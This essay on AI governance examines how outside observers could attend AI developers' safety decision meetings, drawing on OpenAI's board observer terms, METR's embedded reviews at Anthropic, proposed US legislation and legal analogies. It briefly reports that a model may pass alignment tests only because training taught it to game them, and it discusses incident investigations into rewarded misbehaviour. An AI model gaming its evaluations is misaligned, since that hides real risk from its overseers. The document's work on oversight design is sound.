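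Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, instead wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough. Under his approach, the outsider closest to the decision would be an official.

The bill would also make it harder in one respect for an outsider to learn what happened in a meeting. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill has no whistleblower protections, although an earlier bill had a well-drafted section on them. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the under secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. The post adds that the sponsors intend the bill to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

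Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the end of November. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Promises to the White House and access for government testers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

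The companies agreed to four layers of checks: technical controls, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage on the committee, which is to "oversee and receive reports from" both the internal teams and the outside auditors. An auditor could therefore take a concern to the directors instead of leaving it with the managers who run the controls. But the Accord doesn't entitle the auditor to be told what the directors do about it.

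Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. They conceded that turning these steps into law might make sense as the technology develops.

Governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do so under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on risks and how to reduce them. Such research can involve frequent discussion with a company's safety staff, but the announced terms do not include attending the meetings where executives weigh the results.

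Trump widened this kind of access in June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order's voluntary framework as a continuation of the commitments the Biden administration obtained from developers in 2023. The order asks companies to give the government a month with advanced models before release; an earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Government testers could learn how good a model is at hacking without learning who inside the company argued against releasing it.

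### The observer on OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and has its headquarters in California. In 2024 it set out to restructure its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. They reviewed the plan for about a year and attached conditions to their consent.

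One condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, gives the chair of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee "full observation rights to attend all PBC [public benefit corporation] Board and committee meetings". The chair also receives everything regularly shared with the PBC board, and anything else shared with it about safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the right in almost identical words. Neither text makes an exception for legal advice or commercial negotiations.

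Zico Kolter held the post when the agreements took effect. He must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, so he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. His committee has considerable powers that METR's team at Anthropic lacks. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.

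He is only partly an outsider, though. He doesn't work for OpenAI's management and has an academic career elsewhere. But the nonprofit he helps run appoints and removes the company's directors, and owned roughly a quarter of the company when the restructuring closed. His committee also oversees the decisions he would be observing, so he would partly be judging his own work.

The people he answers to are not very separate from the people he watches either. The memorandum required only one other director of the nonprofit to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The rest may serve on both boards, with annual training to remind them that their duties are to the mission. So when Kolter reports to the nonprofit's board on a meeting of the company's board, many of the same people may have been at that meeting.

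Kolter's right to attend covers the board and its committees, but not the Safety Advisory Group or the discussions in which OpenAI's leadership acts on the group's advice. His right to information depends on what the directors receive, so if managers settle a dispute about a test without telling the board, the agreement doesn't oblige them to tell him. He would have to use his committee's powers to ask, and he would first need some reason to suspect there had been a dispute.

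The attorneys general did not secure seats for themselves. California's attorney general can meet the company's senior managers every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. OpenAI has to help set an agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a new controlling owner, and can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense. The attorney general also gets advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. These meetings let California regularly ask how OpenAI decided to release a model, but the answers will come from managers, weeks or months after the decision.

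The agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, when they deal with safety and security. Some of the company's critics were fairly satisfied with this part of the outcome. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, called the legal protection of the mission "a critical foundational requirement". An observer is more useful under such a rule because it provides a standard for judging what the directors say. If they discuss what a delay would cost the shareholders, Kolter can point out that they aren't allowed to weigh it.

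Other developers might not have to accept the same terms. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity wanted their consent to a valuable transaction. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent charity. Still, OpenAI agreed to a one-sentence right of attendance, which makes it harder for developers to claim that such a right is too complicated to draft.

### Amodei's proposal to make access compulsory

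Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, after Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress. The essay suggested five elements for a law on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the first two are risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The last two elements would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the industry advances.

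The third element would require every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. The evaluators would independently judge whether these measures were adequate and confirm that they worked as the company stated, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report that draws on The Hill.

None of these accounts mentions meetings, but the evaluators' task would give them a good argument for attending. A meeting in which executives can stop a dangerous release is a risk control, and probably one of a developer's most important. An evaluator who has to confirm that it works as stated could reasonably ask to observe it. But if legislators copied the phrase "employee-like access" from the voluntary promises, it would be just as ambiguous in law, and courts would have to decide whether it covers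 such a meeting.

In thezvi, Mowshowitz supports the idea and says existing access falls short partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. A statute could help, since a company can't quietly reinterpret it as it can its own promise. Mowshowitz also asks who would decide whether a company's risk assessment is good enough. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy, so he expects companies to game a requirement for documents if they want to. An observer in the meeting could see which document the executives used.

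Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants the law that Amodei describes. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court in Washington, prove an imminent risk, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The risk had to be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that companies would be writing their own safety standards, but it praised the access the draft gave to evaluators.

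Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law, and that new ideas such as those on pacing still had to be turned into legislative language. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply and finds it inadequate. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay, but said that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports his suggestion that, as a test, somebody write the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

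Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to regulating models one by one, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do. They fear that dangerous companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who must certify a model as safe, but a smaller one for an observer who reports only that the executives disagreed, or that they approved a model before its tests were complete. Neither report requires predicting what the model will do.

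The proposal may not be adopted soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed, and that Congress was unlikely to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

### When the observer works for the government

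An official with the necessary statutory power can order a company to produce a missing test result, whereas METR can only ask for it. Under the AI Act, a developer that withholds information from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which would be negligible for a company of that size. An official may also know things the company doesn't, such as classified intelligence about a group trying to steal the model.

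These powers also give managers a reason to keep an official from hearing that the team skipped a required test. They may bring a lawyer to the meeting, or discuss the test the day before without the official. If the official does hear about the skipped test and does nothing, the agency would find it awkward to punish the company later, and the company would point out that a government official had been at the meeting.

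An official's notes may also become public records. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a competitor or a journalist, can request documents that a federal agency holds. The act exempts confidential commercial information, which would probably cover much of what people say about an unreleased model. Congress wrote a separate exemption for records of bank examinations, but AI developers would have to rely on the general one and perhaps argue about it in court. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. A law that sends officials into meetings would need a similar provision for their notes. The federal act generally does not cover a private auditor's notes unless an agency obtains them, which is one practical advantage of licensed assessors over officials.

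Officials also work for politicians, who have strong and changeable views about AI. On 12 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that OpenAI should remove Astra from public use "NOW" if it could not guarantee the model's safety (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Two days later, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN). An official in a release meeting that week would have known the president's view and might have hesitated to write down a serious concern. Under a different president, an official might feel pressure to find one. Auditors face commercial pressures, but they don't usually change their opinion of AI because of an election.

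A law that forced American developers to admit officials could also face a constitutional challenge, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand. The Court said it had recognised only four industries (liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards) as so closely regulated that owners could expect little privacy. AI developers might well argue that their meetings deserve more protection than a hotel register. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a licence to train the largest models and making attendance a condition of it, or by letting a company object to a judge before the official arrives. If a developer agrees to admit the official, as OpenAI agreed to its terms with the attorneys general, its consent mostly removes the constitutional problem.

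## What should an observer be there to do?

Amodei's September pledge gave embedded evaluators three jobs: checking compliance, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. These jobs can conflict. An evaluator who helps a team improve its alignment tests is badly placed to judge later whether the tests are any good, and the team may be slow to ask for help from someone who also reports incidents.

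A purpose limit is a rule that sets out why an observer attends meetings and how they may use what they hear. It protects the company from an observer who looks into unrelated business. It also helps the observer explain to a manager why they want to attend a particular meeting, and gives them grounds to complain if the company keeps inviting them to meetings that don't serve the purpose.

### Four jobs and the meetings they need

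Suppose a developer's policy says that executives must see the results of every biological test before they approve a release. To check that they did, an observer has to attend the approval meeting and know the policy well. A lawyer or an accountant could do this, and would seldom need to speak except to ask which document was on the screen. The observer then reports whether the executives saw all the results, and that report would be hard to dispute.

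A company can follow every step and still reach a poor conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tried to judge the conclusion itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have learned that from the dates and signatures on a file. An observer with this job needs scientific training, a right to ask questions, and access to the earlier meetings where researchers argue about what a result means, because the team has probably settled on one interpretation by the time of the approval meeting.

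Observers may not be able to do this job properly yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" where the danger is that humans lose control of AI. Companies seldom make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, she writes, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game the test. If she is right, an observer can offer an informed opinion on whether a decision was sound, but shouldn't present that opinion as certification. Her objection applies less to checks on whether a company followed its procedures, because the company's own policy supplies the standard.

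After an incident, an observer may be there to gather evidence. METR has proposed independent investigations of the kind that followed the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. To find out, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR admits that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

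An investigator would want to attend the meetings where staff reconstruct what happened and choose a remedy. But it is better to question people privately, since a leading question in front of several witnesses can affect what they all remember. An investigator who attended the meeting that approved the model is also a witness, so somebody else should lead the inquiry.

An adviser has to speak, and should join early, while the team can still change its plans. Reviewing can turn into advising without anyone deciding that it should. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The updated version took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. This probably produced a better report, but a reviewer who works this way will sometimes judge text that their own comments helped to shape. METR included an appendix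 on the differences between the two versions, so readers can at least follow what happened.

| Purpose | Most useful meetings | Expertise | May the observer speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking procedure | Formal approvals | The company's policy; audit | Only to clarify facts |
| Judging soundness | Technical reviews before the approval, and the approval itself | The science of the tests and the risk | Yes, to ask questions |
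| Gathering evidence after an incident | Incident reviews and decisions on remedies | Investigation, security, model behaviour | Mostly in private interviews |
| Advising | Early planning, draft assessments | The problem at hand | Yes, including recommendations |

One observer could reasonably check that an approval meeting follows procedure and also judge whether the decision is sound, but advice is best left to someone else. An observer who recommended a safeguard has a motive to believe it works, much as one who voted for a release has a motive to defend it.

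### Where the information may go

Companies that worry about leaks often try to keep outsiders out of the room. But a company can restrict access and use separately, so it could let an observer hear everything and limit what they do with the information.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most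 of the evidence METR found most informative.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it might have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company could also make it whenever evidence was embarrassing. To compensate for the redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly how much they are taking on trust, though they still have to trust METR on the substance.

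An observer could report to audiences other than the public. For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If an observer's notes were shared the same way, directors would learn that two scientists had doubted a test, while the public would learn only that the company had left a doubt unresolved.

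An observer's mandate could let a regulator use the observer's notes to decide where to investigate, but require it to find its own evidence before fining anyone. Staff would then have less to fear from speaking honestly in a meeting, and the regulator could still act on a serious breach, although more slowly. The regulator would have to sign the mandate, because a contract between only the company and the observer wouldn't bind it.

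An organisation may also use information from one project in another. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that Anthropic had shared some of the non-public evidence behind its February report with METR as part of other collaborations. This presumably helped METR review the report. But a company that shares a staff survey for a research project and later finds it cited in a critical review may share less next time. A purpose limit should state whether the observer's organisation may reuse material in this way.

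### Keeping one developer's secrets from another

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI among the other companies that have given it access. A developer will therefore want to know who else at METR can learn what an observer heard. Organisations handle this with information barriers, which are rules and technical controls that keep one group's information from another. METR, for example, separates its embedded team at Anthropic from its other staff.

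METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how its barriers work day to day. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the unreleased model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions. The policy warns them not to bet on public prediction markets about things they may have inside knowledge of, or confirm that METR does *not* have access to a model, because a few denials can reveal by elimination which models it does have access to.

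Such measures work better for files than for what observers remember. An observer who hears at one company that a training method made a model deceptive can't forget it while working at another, and probably shouldn't. If the second company is about to use the same method, the public would want the observer to warn it, but the barrier forbids this. One solution is to let the observer ask the first company for permission to pass on a specific technical warning without naming the source. The company would have to answer within a few days, and the observer could publicly report a refusal in general terms.

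Barriers also have to account for social ties outside work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Mother Jones notes that Cotra, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Nothing in that article suggests that either has passed on a secret, but METR would be sensible to consider such ties before deciding who attends which company's meetings.

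Someone may also steal the notes. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill, and others probed METR's systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. Notes from safety meetings at three rival developers would be a much more attractive target. The simplest precaution is for the observer to keep each company's notes on that company's own equipment.

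### The competition-law problem

Competition law in the United States and the European Union can apply to rivals who never meet but coordinate through an intermediary. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had knowingly helped cartels in plastic additives by organising meetings and handling data, although it sold no additives itself. An honest observer is in a very different position, but could still pass on enough information between developers to create a competition law problem.

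An observer who attends meetings at competing developers could reveal one company's plans to another while trying to encourage caution. For example, the observer might hear one developer decide to delay a release by six weeks, then tell executives at a second, who are wondering whether they can risk a delay, that they "may not be the only ones". The second company can now slow down, or keep its prices up, with less fear of losing customers.

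Release dates, prices and plans for computing power are the most dangerous subjects. A description of a safety fault is much less sensitive, especially if it omits the product and the timing. The organisation can reduce the risk by using a separate team for each developer and having a lawyer check anything it sends to more than one developer.

The problem becomes harder if developers agree to slow down together, as Amodei wants, and rely on evaluators to confirm that everyone complies. An evaluator who tells each company only that the others are keeping their promises reveals much less than one who describes their training schedules. But competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break competition law however careful the evaluator is, so they would probably need government approval first.

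### Apple's monitor

An e-book price-fixing case against Apple led to a long dispute about what an outside monitor was there to do. In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had played a central role in a conspiracy with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction required an external monitor for two years, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

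The injunction required the monitor to review Apple's antitrust policies and training, as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and to judge whether they were reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. Within weeks Bromwich asked to meet Apple's senior executives and directors. He evidently thought he couldn't assess a company's compliance without talking to the people who ran it.

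Apple objected that Bromwich had started before the 90 days were up and was conducting a roving investigation of people who had little to do with e-books. It also complained about his rate of $1,100 an hour and his first bill of about $138,000 for two weeks' work. When Apple went to court to stop him, Bromwich filed a sworn statement supporting the government, and Apple argued that this proved he was biased. Judge Cote refused to suspend the monitoring or remove him.

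In February 2014 the federal appeals court in New York also refused to suspend the monitoring, but it recorded a fairly narrow reading of Bromwich's mandate, which the government had accepted. He could assess whether Apple had a suitable compliance programme and had explained it to its executives, directors and staff, but not whether those people were obeying the antitrust laws. He could demand documents and interviews only on subjects relevant to that assessment. In May 2015 the same court declined to disqualify him, although it criticised his decision to file a statement in Apple's dispute with the government. The monitoring ended that October, after the Justice Department advised against extending it. The department said that Apple had improved its compliance programme, but complained that the company had never really cooperated with the monitor.

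The court's distinction would matter a great deal at an AI developer. Suppose an observer's mandate is to review "the release procedure". On the narrow reading, the observer could ask the chief executive whether she knew that the policy required a second test, but not why she approved the model without one, because that would be investigating her conduct. Apple and Bromwich spent months in court over a similar ambiguity, and two more sentences in the injunction might have prevented much of that dispute. An observer should also avoid taking sides in litigation about their own appointment and leave the response to the body that appointed them.

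### Reports without punishment in aviation

American airlines have a more cooperative arrangement. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which dates from the 1990s, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake, usually within 24 hours. The report goes to a committee that typically has one member from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, one from the airline and one from the pilots' union. The members try to agree on what went wrong and what to do about it, such as extra training for the pilot or a clearer checklist for everybody.

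If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not use it to fine the pilot or suspend their licence, and the airline agrees not to use it for discipline. These protections do not cover reports involving crimes, alcohol or drugs, deliberate falsification, or intentional disregard for safety. The FAA and the airline accept these limits on punishment because they would otherwise never hear about many mistakes.

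The FAA's representative takes part in the committee's decisions, which goes well beyond observing. An AI developer could still set up a similar committee of one manager, one outside evaluator and one person chosen by the staff. An engineer who realised she had started internal use before the tests were complete could report it to the committee, with a written promise that the company wouldn't punish her. Such a promise would be valuable to staff after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

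Protecting people in return for reporting their mistakes would be harder to make work at AI companies than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake gets protection for their licence, whereas an AI engineer has no licence to lose and mainly needs protection from their employer. Most AI companies also have no union that could enforce the promise. The bargain can fail even in aviation. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008, when the airline and the union couldn't agree on how far it should protect pilots from company discipline.

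### Hearing of a different danger

A purpose limit is harder to defend when something unexpected happens. Suppose a developer admits an observer only to check its release procedure. Before the meeting starts, she overhears one engineer tell another that somebody has copied an unreleased model to a server outside the company, and that the security team hopes to resolve the problem before the chief executive finds out. This has nothing to do with the release procedure, but if criminals now have the model, many people could be in danger.

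Saying nothing about the theft would be very hard to justify, although the observer has reasons to stay silent. A company that knows she will respect the limit is more likely to let her into the next meeting, and she may have misunderstood, since her expertise is in procedures and not in security. Silence is also right for most of what an observer overhears, such as a quarrel with a supplier. But if the theft led to deaths and people learned that an outside safety observer had known about it, few would trust such observers again.

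Telling someone senior inside the company is quick and corrects most misunderstandings. Transluce already has such a route at OpenAI for disputes over access. In this example, escalation would probably work, because the chief executive doesn't know about the theft and would want to. It wouldn't work if the chief executive already knew and had decided to keep it secret.

An observer who comes across evidence of wrongdoing outside her mandate could have a duty to report it to the authorities. The injunction against Apple imposed this duty on its monitor, Bromwich, who had no authority to look for antitrust violations but had to give the government any evidence of one he came across. The same rule would suit an AI developer, because the observer could not use a narrow mandate as a pretext for a wide search, but would not have to ignore what she heard. The American Bar Association's model rules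 contain a weaker version, which permits but does not require lawyers to break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

An observer should probably have a duty to report, rather than permission to. If reporting is optional, she will worry about being invited back, and the company can treat her choice to report as a betrayal. Staff may talk less freely around an observer who has this duty, but the effect should be small if the duty covers only dangers to life or to critical systems, since few ordinary remarks in a meeting come close to that.

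A workable rule would combine the two steps. The observer tells a named director at once, and if the company has neither reported the danger nor shown that she was mistaken within 24 hours, she goes to the authorities. She goes to them immediately if waiting could lead to deaths or if the directors are themselves involved. In California, she could go to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. The observer should report what she heard and from whom, and leave specialists to interpret it.

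### A model mandate

The terms below are illustrative and do not come from any existing agreement. They are meant for a developer that has accepted the duty to report and an observer who checks procedure and records open concerns.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The observer checks whether the company follows its written safety procedure and notes which concerns remain open when it decides. The observer does not advise on the decision or investigate incidents. |
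| Meetings | The observer may attend any meeting where staff, executives or directors approve, or recommend approving, further training, internal use or release. The company sends the papers two working days ahead. The observer may ask questions, including why somebody approved a departure from the procedure. A separate rule covers removal from particular agenda items. |
| Permitted uses | The observer may publish whether the company followed the procedure, and the gist of any open concern, without naming employees. The directors receive the full notes. A regulator that has signed the mandate may use the notes as a lead, but must find its own evidence before it punishes anyone. |
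| Information barrier | The notes stay on the company's equipment. Colleagues who work with a rival developer may not see them. The observer may ask the company to release a technical warning to others, and the company answers within five working days. |
| Exceptions | If the observer learns of a serious danger to life or to critical systems, the observer tells a named director at once. The observer tells the authorities if the company has neither reported the danger nor shown within 24 hours that there is none, and does so immediately if delay could cost lives or the directors are involved. |
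| Expiry | The mandate ends after 12 months unless both sides renew it in writing. The observer keeps commercial details confidential for a further two years. The duty to report a danger heard during the mandate does not expire. |

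## When should an observer leave, and who decides?

A right to attend every safety decision meeting is worth little if the company can send the observer out whenever the discussion gets difficult. But a workable agreement has to allow some exclusions, because a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its lawyers' advice and its trade secrets private. The agreement also has to settle when the observer should stop attending for good. Most existing contracts leave that decision to the company, which has the most to gain from an early exit.

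### What an investor's observer may miss

Venture capital lawyers have long drafted such exclusions. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes model contracts for start-ups and their backers. Its *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) has an optional clause that lets an investor send a non-voting representative to all board meetings, as long as the investor keeps an agreed number of shares. The representative receives the same notices, minutes and papers as the directors and must keep them confidential.

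The company may exclude the representative from all or part of a meeting if attendance would be "reasonably likely" to harm legal privilege, disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information, or put the company at a competitive disadvantage. It may also exclude the representative from any part that relates solely to a subject on which the investor or the representative may have a conflict of interest. Another ground for exclusion, which is optional, is that the investor competes with the company.

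These grounds suit an investor, who mainly wants to know how the investment is doing. At an AI developer, they would cover most of a release meeting, because an unreleased model's test scores and the weaknesses in its safeguards are highly confidential. A company that copied the clause could exclude a safety observer from nearly everything the observer came to hear.

The company also applies the test itself. An investor could argue in court over whether the "reasonably likely" standard was met, but the meeting would be long over by then. The model clause doesn't require the company to give a reason, or even to say that it withheld something.

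Some investors have negotiated better terms. One contract in Law Insider's online collection *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* lets the company exclude an observer only if it believes, on a lawyer's advice, that exclusion is necessary to preserve privilege or protect highly confidential information. A second contract on Law Insider is looser and relies on the company's good faith. A third requires the company to tell the observer when it withholds anything, which would be a sensible minimum for a safety observer too.

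Companies have reason to be careful about people who only listen. NVCA warns in its notes that giving a foreign investor an observer seat can bring the investment under the jurisdiction of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews deals for national security risks. The government can therefore have grounds to review an investment even if the investor has no vote and doesn't control the company.

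### How a listener can destroy privilege

Excluding an observer is probably easiest to defend when the reason is legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. The law protects these communications so that clients will tell their lawyers the truth. If the company lets an outsider listen, a court may decide that the conversation was not confidential, and an opponent in a later lawsuit could then demand to know what the lawyer said.

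Directors count as part of the client for attorney-client privilege, but board observers do not, as Startup Company Lawyer's *What are board observer rights* (2007) explains. The law firm Stradley Ronon's guide *Board Observers* therefore advises companies to reserve an express right to exclude observers from discussions with counsel where the observers' presence might waive privilege. A promise of confidentiality may not help, because a court will ask whether the company shared the advice with an outsider, not only whether the outsider kept it confidential.

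Courts are not much more lenient when the outsider is a government official. According to the law firm K&L Gates, most courts reject "selective waiver", the theory that a company can show privileged material to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The firm cites a 2012 appeals court ruling that such a disclosure waives privilege "as to the world at large".

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to avoid this result by arguing that it had not voluntarily disclosed the privileged papers it gave to a Defense Department audit agency. The federal appeals court in Boston answered that MIT had made its choice when it became a defence contractor and accepted the audits, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A developer that signs a contract to admit an observer would have an even weaker claim that its disclosures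 were involuntary.

Congress has made an exception for bank supervision. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone who submits information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision keeps any privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between disclosing information to their regulators and protecting their lawyers' advice. According to JD Supra's *What’s Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can interview a bank's lawyers in full, although the bank should state on the record that it is not waiving privilege for other purposes. Lawyers disagree about whether a bank must hand over privileged material. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that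 it need not.

This exception doesn't automatically cover a new supervisor. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, the statute did not name it. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, the bureau claimed the same authority as the older banking agencies. Congress settled the matter in 2012 by adding the bureau to the statute. Congress could write a similar exception for observers at AI developers. For now, the law doesn't protect what a developer tells METR or a federal AI official.

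New York's new AI oversight office belongs to the department that supervises the state's banks, and the federal exception covers information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor. A developer's lawyers could argue that the exception therefore covers information submitted to the AI office, but they would be unwise to rely on that argument before a court had accepted it.

Privilege also covers less than a company may suggest. It protects what the client and the lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. If a failed test prompts a lawyer to say that a release could lead to lawsuits, that opinion is privileged but the test result is not, even if the lawyer was in the room when the team reported it. An observer can leave while the lawyer gives the opinion and still insist on hearing about the test.

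### When the company's people leave

Board-observer clauses assume that the outsider is the one who should go. In some other settings, the people under scrutiny leave instead.

A German supervisory board can call in experts to discuss particular subjects, a right that the Federal Court of Justice mentions in a judgment reproduced by Omnilex (2018). Since 2021, under section 109 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board stays out of the meeting when the supervisory board hears the company's auditor as an expert, unless the supervisory board or the committee holding the meeting considers its presence necessary. Germany added this rule after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts included €1.9 billion that probably never existed. An auditor can more easily call the finance director evasive when the finance director isn't in the room, and the managers can't overrule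 the decision to exclude them.

Drug trials separate attendees more strictly. A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review a trial's results while it is running and advise the sponsor (usually the drug's manufacturer) whether to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a closed session for comparing patients who received the drug with those who did not. The FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends limiting that session to the committee's members and the statistician presenting the data. The sponsor can join an open session on subjects such as recruitment, and the committee keeps separate minutes for the two sessions.

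The FDA wants the sponsor out because a company that knew how its drug was doing might change what the trial measures or how it analyses the results. In the early 1990s, a vice-president of the company behind a sepsis treatment did attend the closed session of its trial and saw the interim results. The case still served as a warning a decade later, when the FDA was preparing its first guidance on these committees.

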